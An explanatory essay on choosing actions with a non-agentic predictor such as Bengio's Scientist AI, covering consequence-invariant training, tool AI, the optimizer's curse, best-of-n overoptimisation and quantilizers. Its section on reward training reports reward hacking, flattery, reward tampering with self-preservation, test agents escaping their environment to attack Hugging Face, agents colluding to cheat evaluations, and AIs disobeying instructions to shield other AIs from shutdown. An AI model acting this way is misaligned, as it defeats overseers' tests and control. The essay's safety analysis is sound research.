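# Choosing actions with a non-agentic prediction model instead of training on reward

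## Prediction, agency and reward: what the question asks

A prediction model is a computer system that estimates what is true or what will happen. Meteorologists use such models to forecast rain, and insurers use them to estimate the risk of accidents. Some AI safety researchers want a far more general model, which would take any factual statement in ordinary language and return the probability that it is true. They have asked whether such a model could also be used to choose actions. A short program would query the model for the probability that each available action would achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Most AI agents in 2026 are instead trained on reward, which means that their developers repeatedly adjust the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent. The best-known attempt to avoid training on reward is Scientist AI, a design by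 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director.

Bengio described the idea in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. He said that one can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal, and a safety goal as well, and then "you can actually just produce a policy out of it".

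Suppose a clinic manager tells the program that a vaccine shipment should arrive cold by noon on Friday. The program has three ways to send it. For each one, it gives the predictor the statement "if the clinic sends the shipment this way, it arrives cold by Friday noon". The predictor's answers, invented for this example, are 0.88 for air freight, 0.81 for a road courier and 0.62 for rail. A few lines of code compare the numbers and book the air freight.

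The manager typed the instructed objective, which is a goal that a user states when asking, as opposed to one that training has left in the model. A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. The few lines of code and the predictor together form a policy, although nobody trained it as one.

Managers also care about money, and a probability of success leaves that out. The usual remedy is to compare expected values. The program lists the possible outcomes of an action, weights the value of each by its probability, and adds them up:

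$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a), c)\; u(o)$$

Here *a* is the action, *c* the circumstances, *o* a possible outcome, and *u(o)* how much that outcome is worth by the instructed objective. The notation *do(a)* marks that the program sets the action from outside, and the outcome can then differ from what usually happens when people choose to send things by road. Suppose a cold delivery on time is worth 10,000 euros to the clinic and a failed one nothing, and air freight costs 3,000 euros against 400 for the road courier. Air then comes to 8,800 − 3,000 = 5,800 and road to 8,100 − 400 = 7,700, so the program now books the courier, even though the predictor's three numbers are the same as before.

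The probabilities would also be the same if the manager wanted the vaccine to spoil. This is the main difference between a predictor, which developers train only to give accurate probabilities, and an agent, which selects its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. The predictor gave 0.81 because the evidence supports it, while the code picked the courier because of the outcome that choice leads to. By this definition, the predictor alone is not an agent, but the predictor and the code together at least resemble one. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. On that view, it matters whether the program can book the courier itself or only print the courier's name.

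### Two training signals

Training changes a neural network's parameters, written θ, which are the numbers that set its output for each input. Prediction training and reward training can use the same network and much the same software, but they differ in what determines the changes to θ.

For a predictor, developers need an archive of statements whose truth somebody has already recorded. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if statement *xᵢ* was true and 0 if it was false, and let *q(xᵢ)* be the probability that the network gives it. Training lowers the log loss, averaged over the N statements in the archive:

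$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log q_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-q_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how likely it is to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the output is 0.05. If a network gave the same forecast for a day whose weather is already on record, its log loss would be about 0.05 if the day was dry and about 3.0 if it rained. The loss penalizes needless doubt as well as confident mistakes. When statements of some kind are true in a share *p* of cases and the network gives each a probability *q*, the average loss is −*p* log *q* − (1−*p*) log(1−*q*). This is lowest when *q* = *p*, so the network cannot lower its average loss by shifting its probabilities toward what somebody would like to hear.

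Large language models are also first trained with log loss, but to predict the next word of human text. LawZero points out that their probabilities therefore concern how a passage will continue rather than whether a claim in it is true. For this reason, Scientist AI changes both the target and the data.

Reward training has no archive of right answers. In its simplest form, the policy-gradient update, the network receives a situation *x* and produces an output *a*, to which it had given probability π(*a* | *x*). Then a grader gives that output a score *R*, and the software applies

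$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where *b* is a typical score and η a small step size. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes *a* more probable. An output that scored above *b* becomes more likely next time, and one that scored below it becomes less likely. Nothing in the formula stands for the correct answer. Everything the developers want has to reach the network through *R*, and any route to a high *R* gets reinforcement, including routes that nobody had in mind.

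Log loss is a score, and its negative is mathematically a reward, so the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a forecaster is rewarded for its effects on the world. That depends on whether its outputs can affect their own scores by changing events. When the forecaster is scored on a fixed archive, they can't, because no forecast can change whether it rained last March. If developers instead grade it on future events that its published forecasts can influence, the same formula starts to reward outputs for what they bring about.

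### Why avoid reward training

The plainest reason to avoid training on reward is reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as reaching a high reward through unintended shortcuts in the training environment without solving the task. It occurs whether the score comes from human raters or from an automatic checker that runs code or compares answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites recent evidence that the behaviour generalises. In a mild and familiar case, models learn to flatter because raters tend to score agreeable text above accurate text.

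In a more serious case in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the episode as a reward-hacking operation in which about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat the tests that graded them.

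The other reason is that training on reward can produce goals that nobody chose. Staying in operation, gathering information and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any task, so training that rewards success may also reward these behaviours, which researchers call instrumental goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways for training to go wrong. The developers may state the goal badly, or state it well and still get a system that learned a different goal that also fit all the training examples. The system may also seize the mechanism that issues the reward, which the paper calls reward tampering. The paper cites a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible.

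In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post about that summer's incidents, Bengio hypothesizes that both reward and imitation contributed to the behavior. Models first learn to reproduce text by people who had goals, and they pick up those goals in the process. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by reward, since it is unclear what the protecting system would gain, and easy to explain by human writing, in which people protect their own kind. If he is right, a plain language model with no reward training could still have goals of its own, so leaving out reward would solve only part of the problem. To address the rest, Scientist AI uses a dataset that distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true".

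Other researchers are trying to fix reward training itself. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* finds that runs with reward hacking turn sharply away from certain trusted directions in parameter space, so its method confines each update to those directions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can guarantee that such patches will fail. But he considers even a 1% chance of disaster too high, and argues that people should therefore try different kinds of methods as well. This is a good argument for research on predictors, but it does not establish that reward training is beyond repair.

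### What "without training on reward" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and a design can satisfy one and fail another.

Taken literally, "instead of training on reward" means that no reward appears anywhere in the training data. A rain forecaster fitted to weather records meets this condition, because the records contain temperatures and rainfall but no judgments of whether they were good. The user has to supply any notion of a good outcome when asking for a forecast. The literal reading is unworkable for a general predictor. Human text is full of exam marks, match results, prices and product reviews, and a model trained on text without them would predict poorly how well an action will serve a goal.

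A looser reading allows reward in the training data, as long as the model only predicts it. For example, a freight company could train a model on ten years of deliveries and their customer ratings, then use it to predict the rating of a new delivery. Log loss scores the model only on how well it predicts each rating, whether one star or five, so it gives the model no incentive to bring about five-star ratings.

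On the third reading, nobody selects a model for the results its outputs bring. Suppose the freight company fits ten such models, all by log loss, lets each advise customers for a month, and keeps the one whose customers were happiest. No update used a reward, but the company has still selected a model for its effects on people. If one of the ten was good at talking customers into generous ratings, the company would tend to keep that one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that Scientist AI be trained without such selection, and calls this requirement consequence-invariance. It forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects candidate predictors because of the consequences of deploying them. It even forbids choosing among saved versions of one model by the size of their errors after release.

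| Training arrangement | No reward anywhere | Reward only as something to predict | No selection for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecaster fitted to weather records | yes | yes | yes |
| Freight model fitted to past customer ratings | no | yes | yes |
| Ten freight models, of which the company keeps the one with the happiest customers | no | yes, in the fitting | no |
| Chatbot updated by policy gradient on raters' scores | no | no | no |

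The safety argument depends on the last column. Gaming and unintended goals arise because something in the process favours systems whose outputs earn reward, and including ratings in a dataset does not by itself favour such systems. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow outcomes to be used in training as variables to predict. They also let developers record what happened after a release and add it to a later model's training data as ordinary observations.

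This is harder to keep to than it looks, because a company that withdraws unpopular predictors and sells more of the popular ones is also selecting predictors for their results, though slowly and through sales. None of the three readings restricts what the program around the predictor does. In the clinic example, the code searched for the action with the highest value. That is selection for outcomes, but the code was selecting among couriers and did not change the model.

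### From tool AI to Scientist AI

The idea of a planner that only reports is older than language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, debated it by email with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky described a program that turns the user's request into a measure of value, runs a prediction function on every possible action, and reports the action with the highest value. Tallinn replied that the prediction function worried him. He also asked whether it would not be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise some fixed goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". He already thought such a system enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

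Tallinn classified the possibilities using a scheme from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. In it, oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Adding Tallinn's loop turns Karnofsky's oracle into a genie or a sovereign.

Karnofsky made the case publicly in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that worked on making future AI agents friendly to humans. One of his objections, reprinted in a separate forum post as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group assumed any powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which he called a tool. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another. Tools and agents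 both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. He argued that programmers who can separate these two steps can always have the system summarise the calculation instead of executing the action.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, classified the proposal as a "planning Oracle" in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had resisted the word "oracle" because the oracles he had read about were either confined goal-driven systems or systems with a built-in goal of being helpful, and his tool was supposed to have no goals. Perhaps the most practical objection came from a system administrator in the comments under Karnofsky's essay, who described writing a script that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, giving it the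 power to act with as little human input as possible. On this account, answering and acting are separate steps, but people combine them because waiting for a human is a nuisance.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues first presented Scientist AI in February 2025 as a non-agentic tool with three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions that untrusted AI agents propose, and helping to build more capable AI safely. When Bengio launched LawZero that June, Fortune (2025) described the system as a guardrail that would give probabilities instead of definitive answers. But Bengio (2025) had already suggested in an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that non-agentic AI might be a path towards safe agents.

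By May 2026, Bengio planned to build an agent from Scientist AI. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, recalled that critics had once objected that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would reach a goal. Bengio agreed that he now meant to do more or less that, while keeping the predictor's safety properties, and conceded that he could have explained the idea better before. Instead of adding a loop around a finished model, the developer would train one network to judge both which action to take and how likely that action is to do harm. The two parts would be trained together so that the first does not learn to exploit the second's errors. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the most advanced models. That is probably beyond the means of his nonprofit, LawZero, so companies would have to take on the work, or governments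 or philanthropists would have to pay for it.

The formal argument does not yet cover this plan. Bengio and colleagues published a safety proof in July 2026 for the predictor behind its guardrail, but they list the safety of agents built on that predictor as an open question.

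## Picking the action with the highest predicted value

The clinic's program compared three ways of sending one shipment, but the same procedure works for almost any instruction. Engineers call such a program a scaffold when it is ordinary code around a model. It first turns the instruction into a list of possible outcomes, each with a value, and then collects candidate actions. For each action and each outcome, it gets P(outcome | do(action)) from the predictor. It then calculates each action's expected value and takes the action with the highest. Choosing the action this way causes the procedure's main failure.

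### Three flood measures

A town council can afford one flood measure before winter and wants to keep homes dry. The predictor's outputs here are again invented. Measure A, a set of door barriers, is certain to save 60 homes. Measure B, a pumping station, has a 0.5 probability of being finished before the river rises. It saves 150 homes if it is finished in time and none otherwise. Measure C, a diversion channel, has a 0.1 probability of saving 500 homes and otherwise saves 20. If each home saved counts as 1, B has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 = 75, and C has 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 20 = 68.

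| Measure | Expected homes saved | Chance of saving at least 60 | Chance of saving 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, door barriers | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, pumping station | 75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, diversion channel | 68 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B has the highest expected value. But a council that told the program to keep at least 60 homes dry would get A, and one that set the goal at 500 homes would get C, because neither of the others can reach it. So "take the action most likely to reach the goal" and "take the action with the highest expected value" are different instructions. When Bengio described the idea to 80,000 Hours, he used the probability of reaching a goal. Under that rule, the choice of action can depend heavily on where the user sets the goal. If the goal is 100 homes, the program picks B. If the goal is one home, A and C tie because both are certain to reach it, although C saves more homes on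 average.

Ranking actions by expected value also involves a value judgment. Counting homes treats the 150th dry home as worth as much as the first, but a council that would have to resign if every home flooded may value the first more. If the value of an outcome is the square root of the number of dry homes, A scores 7.7, C scores 6.3 and B, the previous winner, scores 6.1. The predicted probabilities are the same under both scales, so they can't determine which scale is right.

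Somebody therefore has to supply the values. The user can type them in, or the programmer can set defaults. The program can also use the predictor to estimate how highly the council would rate each outcome, which helps because nobody can list in advance a value for everything that might happen. If the diversion channel would flood a downstream farm that nobody thought to list, a predictor trained on decades of council minutes would probably still give the farm some weight. But these values are predictions too, so an action can rank highest because of an error in either the predicted outcome or the value predicted for it.

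### Finding candidates, and the shortcut of asking for the best

The council started from a list of three measures, but most plans are sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are a million six-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. A scaffold that checked a thousand plans a second would need about three billion years to check every twenty-step plan.

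The scaffold needs a short list of plans for the predictor to score. It can simply have a language model write, say, 100 plans. It can also build plans step by step and keep only the most promising beginnings, but then the predictor has to judge unfinished plans. For example, it might have to predict how many homes will stay dry if the council has bought pumps but not yet hired anyone to install them. Either way, the scaffold can't choose a plan that isn't on the list. This limits how good the result can be, and also how strange, since a language model mostly proposes things that people might plausibly have written.

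Comparing even 100 plans with 20 possible outcomes each takes 2,000 queries. A scaffold can avoid most of these by skipping outcomes and values and asking the predictor which plan is best. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a design of this kind. A language model turns each past case, and the current one, into a row of numbers. Without retraining for the task, a separate predictor uses the past cases and their correct answers to give a probability for each possible answer to the current case. A decision rule then picks the most likely answer. The 50 benchmarks included judging whether a software tool suits a request and whether a step in an agent's work was sound. The design chose correctly 84.92% of the time, against 78.80% when the same language model saw past examples in its prompt and answered directly. Part of the gain came from using more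 past examples; when both methods had the same examples, the design reached 82.33%.

A predictor and a one-line rule are enough to get these good results, but the benchmarks have right answers, and the labels on past cases determine what counts as "best". If earlier councils preferred safe measures, the predictor would learn to favour A. A new council willing to take more risk would then have to relabel the past cases, whereas with the longer procedure it would only have to edit its list of values. Labels may also record what people chose rather than what worked. Mo and colleagues point out that the same predictor can estimate consequences instead, if the records contain actions and their results. The shortcut is best kept for decisions where the user's idea of success stays the same.

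### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the council considers ten measures, each of which would really save 75 homes. The predictor's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 homes. The scaffold picks the measure with the highest estimate. Since the measures are equally good, this is the one with the largest upward error. Its estimate averages about 90 homes, but the measure saves only 75.

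Considering more candidates widens the gap. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation *s*, the winner's average error is about 1.5*s* with 10 candidates, 2.5*s* with 100 and 3.2*s* with 1,000. With 1,000 equally good measures, the winning forecast would be about 107 homes, but the council would still get 75. The average error keeps growing slowly with the number of candidates *n*, and approaches *s*√(2 ln *n*) when *n* is large.

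*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. It was written for decision analysts, who rank investments by estimated value much as the scaffold ranks flood measures. It showed that people who take such estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though less quickly than first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised to 0.54. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time at that separation and 92% of the time at two standard deviations, where the average disappointment is still 0.21.

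When every estimate is equally uncertain, the scaffold chooses about as well as its information allows, and only the forecast is too high. The choice gets worse too when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose the town's engineers know one measure well. It would save 75 homes, and the predictor's estimate is typically off by 5. The language model has also proposed 100 speculative measures. Each would really save 50 homes, but the predictor's estimates for them are typically off by 20. The highest of these estimates will be about 50 + 2.5 × 20 = 100, so the scaffold picks that measure and saves 25 fewer homes than the engineers' measure would have.

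An ideal predictor would not have this problem. Scientist AI's training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on all the data. If an estimate is the average of a measure's value given all the evidence, it stays right on average even when it is the highest, because the ranking follows from the same evidence and adds no information. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, so the curse still applies to the extent that the trained network falls short of the ideal.

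*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that a very accurate predictor makes this distance too small to matter. The paper examines programs that assign refugees to cities by predicting where each person is most likely to find work, for which published studies estimated employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani et al. built artificial data that closely resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then applied a published method that uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate the benefit. It estimated a gain of around 60%, but the true gain was zero.

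The usual checks did not reveal the model's faults. Bastani and colleagues show that the false gains can appear even if the model is stable, accurate on cases it has not seen, and well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 80% happen about 80% of the time. Those checks cover the kind of assignment that people made in the past. The optimizer then moves people into placements that are rare in the past data, where the model's errors can be large and all in the same direction. After the researchers shared this criticism with the teams behind two of the published methods, one team established its gains by a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes. So the real programs may well work, but a scaffold's forecast for the action it has chosen is poor evidence of how well that action will do.

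Systems built on language models show the same pattern. In Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best-scoring one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so the program was mostly choosing among changes that made the instructions worse.

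### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers of language models use much the same procedure, called best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers to one prompt, a second model scores them, and a few lines of code return the answer with the highest score. The scoring model, called a reward model, is a predictor that developers fit to records of which of two answers people preferred. Developers often later use it for reward training, but best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. Experiments with best-of-*n* sampling therefore show what happens when a program picks the option that a learned predictor rates highest, although the predictor forecasts human approval instead of events, as in the flood example.

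The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's preferences, then picked whichever of *n* answers a small model scored highest. As *n* grew, the gold score of the picked answers rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising.

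To describe the curve, they measured how far selection shifts the answers away from what the model ordinarily writes. The measure, called KL divergence, depends only on *n*:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of this number, the average gain in gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α gives the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly it wears off. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and declines from there. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 recorded comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

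Ordinary random error does not explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues analyzed the case where a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking the highest score then partly selects for noise, but the true quality of the winner still rises with its score, though more slowly. This matches the example of the ten equal flood measures, where the forecast was wrong but the choice did no damage. For the gold score to fall, there must be something like the speculative measures, whose estimates varied more than those of the other measures.

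Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but that the scores of wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. With a few candidates, the averages decide and selection helps. With many, the top score comes from whichever group has more extreme scores, so a wrong answer wins. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

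$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it happens at about 3,000. A developer who tested the second system with 100 candidates would probably see steady improvement and no sign that searching more candidates would ruin the results. These numbers are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, but their sensitivity to the standard deviations is a good reason not to extrapolate from small tests.

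Picking the highest-scoring answer from too many candidates can greatly reduce accuracy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) had a small language model answer grade-school maths problems and used a reward model to pick among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The language model had written some correct answers to these tasks, but picking by score discarded nearly all of them.

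How good best-of-*n* looks also depends on the measure, as it did for the council. *Win rate* is how often the selected answer beats a comparison answer, by any margin. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives favourable guarantees for best-of-*n* by win rate, while earlier work had found it suboptimal for expected reward. A method that usually wins narrowly but occasionally loses badly can have a high win rate and a low expected reward. Rare large losses are a serious concern for a scaffold that acts in the world, so the win-rate result is of limited reassurance.

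### Searching less

The cheapest remedy is to consider fewer candidates. How many is too many depends on how much the predictor has learned, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have put numbers on this. They repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with newer models, up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that, in a simplified model, no method of selection can gain more than

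$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, *K* is the KL divergence allowed for the selection, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If the predictor has little relevant data, more search brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

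The experiments agreed well with this. The highest achievable gold score grew in line with √(ln *M*), which increases by only about 40% when the training data grows 500-fold. Since *K* is roughly ln *n* − 1, the number of candidates worth considering grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data. If the same holds for predictors of events, a scaffold can search widely among delivery routes, which companies have tried millions of times, but should search very little among flood measures that nobody has built.

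Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early that doesn't require knowing the right answers. While the model is producing candidates, a program fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores, treats the curve with the higher average as the right answers, and estimates *n*\* from the two. The rule assumes that right answers score higher on average. If the predictor rates wrong answers higher, the rule swaps the labels without any sign of the error.

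### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommended correcting the estimates before comparing them, a practice they described as "disciplined skepticism". The correction pulls every estimate toward what such actions usually achieve, and it pulls shaky estimates further. If the true values of comparable actions are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate for action *a* has an error of standard deviation *s_a*, the corrected value is

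$$\tilde V(a) = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_a^2}\,\big(\hat V(a) - m\big)$$

Suppose flood measures usually save about 50 homes, give or take 10. The speculative measure had an estimate of 100 and a typical error of 20, so the fraction is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 and the corrected value is 60. The engineers' measure had an estimate of 75 and a typical error of 5, which gives a fraction of 0.8 and a corrected value of 70. The scaffold now picks the engineers' measure and forecasts that it will save 70 homes, slightly fewer than the 75 it will save.

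The correction depends on knowing *m*, τ and the size of each error. It can also lead the council to reject a good measure. If one of the speculative measures would actually save 100 homes, it also gets a corrected value of about 60, and the council never builds it. If all the errors have the same size, shrinking lowers every above-average estimate without changing the order, so it corrects the overestimate but doesn't change which measure the council chooses.

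Hu and Tang's experiments support this. In rounds with 16 test questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantage overstated their real one by 5.0 points on average, and shrinking the estimates reduced the overstatement to 0.6 points. But complete runs that used a rule based on shrunken estimates to decide which rewrites to keep ended up no better than runs that kept the top scorer.

Shrinking can also introduce errors. In one example that Bastani and colleagues constructed, a model pulls its estimates toward zero wherever it has little data, which is a standard way to avoid overfitting. This creates a systematic error that an optimizer can exploit. In the flood example, if untried measures are mostly worse than the average of 50 homes, pulling their estimates toward 50 makes the worst of them look better than they are.

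A user who mainly wants a forecast that isn't overstated can instead test the chosen action again with fresh data. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the overstatement on average, although single results were still off by about 6 points. Retesting works for instructions that a computer can test in minutes, but the council can't build its pumping station twice. It could use a second predictor to evaluate the action, but Bastani and colleagues found that using separate models to choose and evaluate doesn't solve the problem, because models of the same kind tend to make the same systematic mistakes.

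### Penalising uncertainty

Shrinking requires an idea of what is normal for a class of actions. A scaffold can also subtract a penalty that grows with the predictor's uncertainty about its own estimate:

$$V_{\text{pen}}(a) = \hat V(a) - \lambda\, s_a$$

With λ = 2, the speculative measure scores 100 − 40 = 60 and the engineers' measure scores 75 − 10 = 65, so the engineers' measure ranks first. With λ = 1, the scores are 80 and 70, so the speculative measure ranks first. The method doesn't determine λ, so somebody has to choose it by trial or judgment.

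The penalty is for cases where a predicted probability, such as the pumping station's 0.5, might be badly wrong. This uncertainty is different from the risk in an action's outcome. Even an accurate 0.5 describes a gamble, and a council that dislikes gambles can express this through the values it gives to outcomes. A scaffold that confuses uncertainty with risk will avoid well-understood gambles for no good reason, or treat a wild guess as if it were a coin toss.

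This uncertainty is difficult to measure. Yu and colleagues used a second, smaller network, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The small network makes larger errors on answers unlike those in its training, so the size of its error serves as the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on the grade-school maths problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates, compared with 71.5% without it. The penalty adds about as much computation as scoring the answers, and the small network needs no human labels.

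The same study also found that on the harder reasoning tasks, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and return the most typical answer, which is the kind the penalty favours. With 512 candidates, this gave 22.1% accuracy, against 11.0% for the reward model and the penalty together. The reward model's scores did more harm than good on these tasks, and the penalty only partly corrected for them. A scaffold that always chooses typical answers will also rarely find the unusual plan that a person would have missed, and finding such plans is one of the main reasons for using a powerful predictor.

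Bengio favours a stricter version for Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the network would give a confidence interval with each probability and could then reject a question when its answer isn't reliable. The guardrail that checks actions for harm would use the same estimates. This works as long as the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Picking the action with the highest penalised value still selects for errors, because it favours actions whose uncertainty the network has underestimated. I expect the network to underestimate its uncertainty less often than it gets the values wrong, but nobody has shown this for a general predictor.

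### Quantilizers

All of these corrections require some knowledge of where the predictor errs. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed a method that doesn't. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem by describing a system that is told only to win money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's solution, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution γ, such as the actions people would take in the situation, weighted by their likelihood. It sorts these actions by expected value and picks at random from the top share *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

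This puts a limit on harm. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranking actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

If one in 10,000 of the plans that engineers would ordinarily propose floods the next village, then a 0.1-quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 100. This holds no matter how wrong the predictor is, even if the council forgot to mention the village. *When to use quantilization* restates another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected value of all methods that keep every action's probability within a given multiple of its base probability. With *q* = 1 the method imitates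 the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes ordinary maximising and the guarantee disappears.

This kind of caution can reduce the number of homes saved. Suppose the number saved by each proposed plan is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the predictor makes no errors. The best of 1,000 plans would save about 82 homes on average, while a plan picked at random from the top tenth would save about 68.

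The same bound applies when a scaffold samples *n* plans from a language model and takes the best, because no plan is more than *n* times as likely to win as it was to appear in a single draw. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer that uses the language model as its base distribution. A search through all possible plans has no such limit, since it can settle on a plan that nobody would ever have proposed. This is a safety argument for letting a generator propose the candidates and keeping *n* small.

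A quantilizer protects against rare disasters but does little about common mistakes. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues on hard reasoning tasks, most of the model's answers were wrong before any selection, so a bound of 512 times the original error rate was above 100% and gave no protection.

Long plans are another difficulty. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability multiply across steps. If a scaffold quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with *q* = 0.1, a harmful combination of steps can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but then the scaffold has to commit to a plan in advance and can't re-optimise as the situation changes.

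Safety also depends heavily on specifying the base distribution γ well, as MIRI stresses in its announcement. Human engineers rarely propose plans that would drown the next village. In practice, though, a scaffold would use a language model's proposals, and a model that has learned to game its tests during reward training may propose harmful plans so often that the risk is too high even before it is multiplied by 1/*q*.

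## Why conditioning on data is not the same as choosing

A quantilizer starts from what people would ordinarily do and shifts towards actions with higher predicted value. A predictor trained on records of past decisions can produce such a shift more simply. The program conditions the predictor on somebody having reached the goal, and the predictor outputs the action that person probably took. This method, called success conditioning, needs no list of candidate actions and no search, because the output is already an action.

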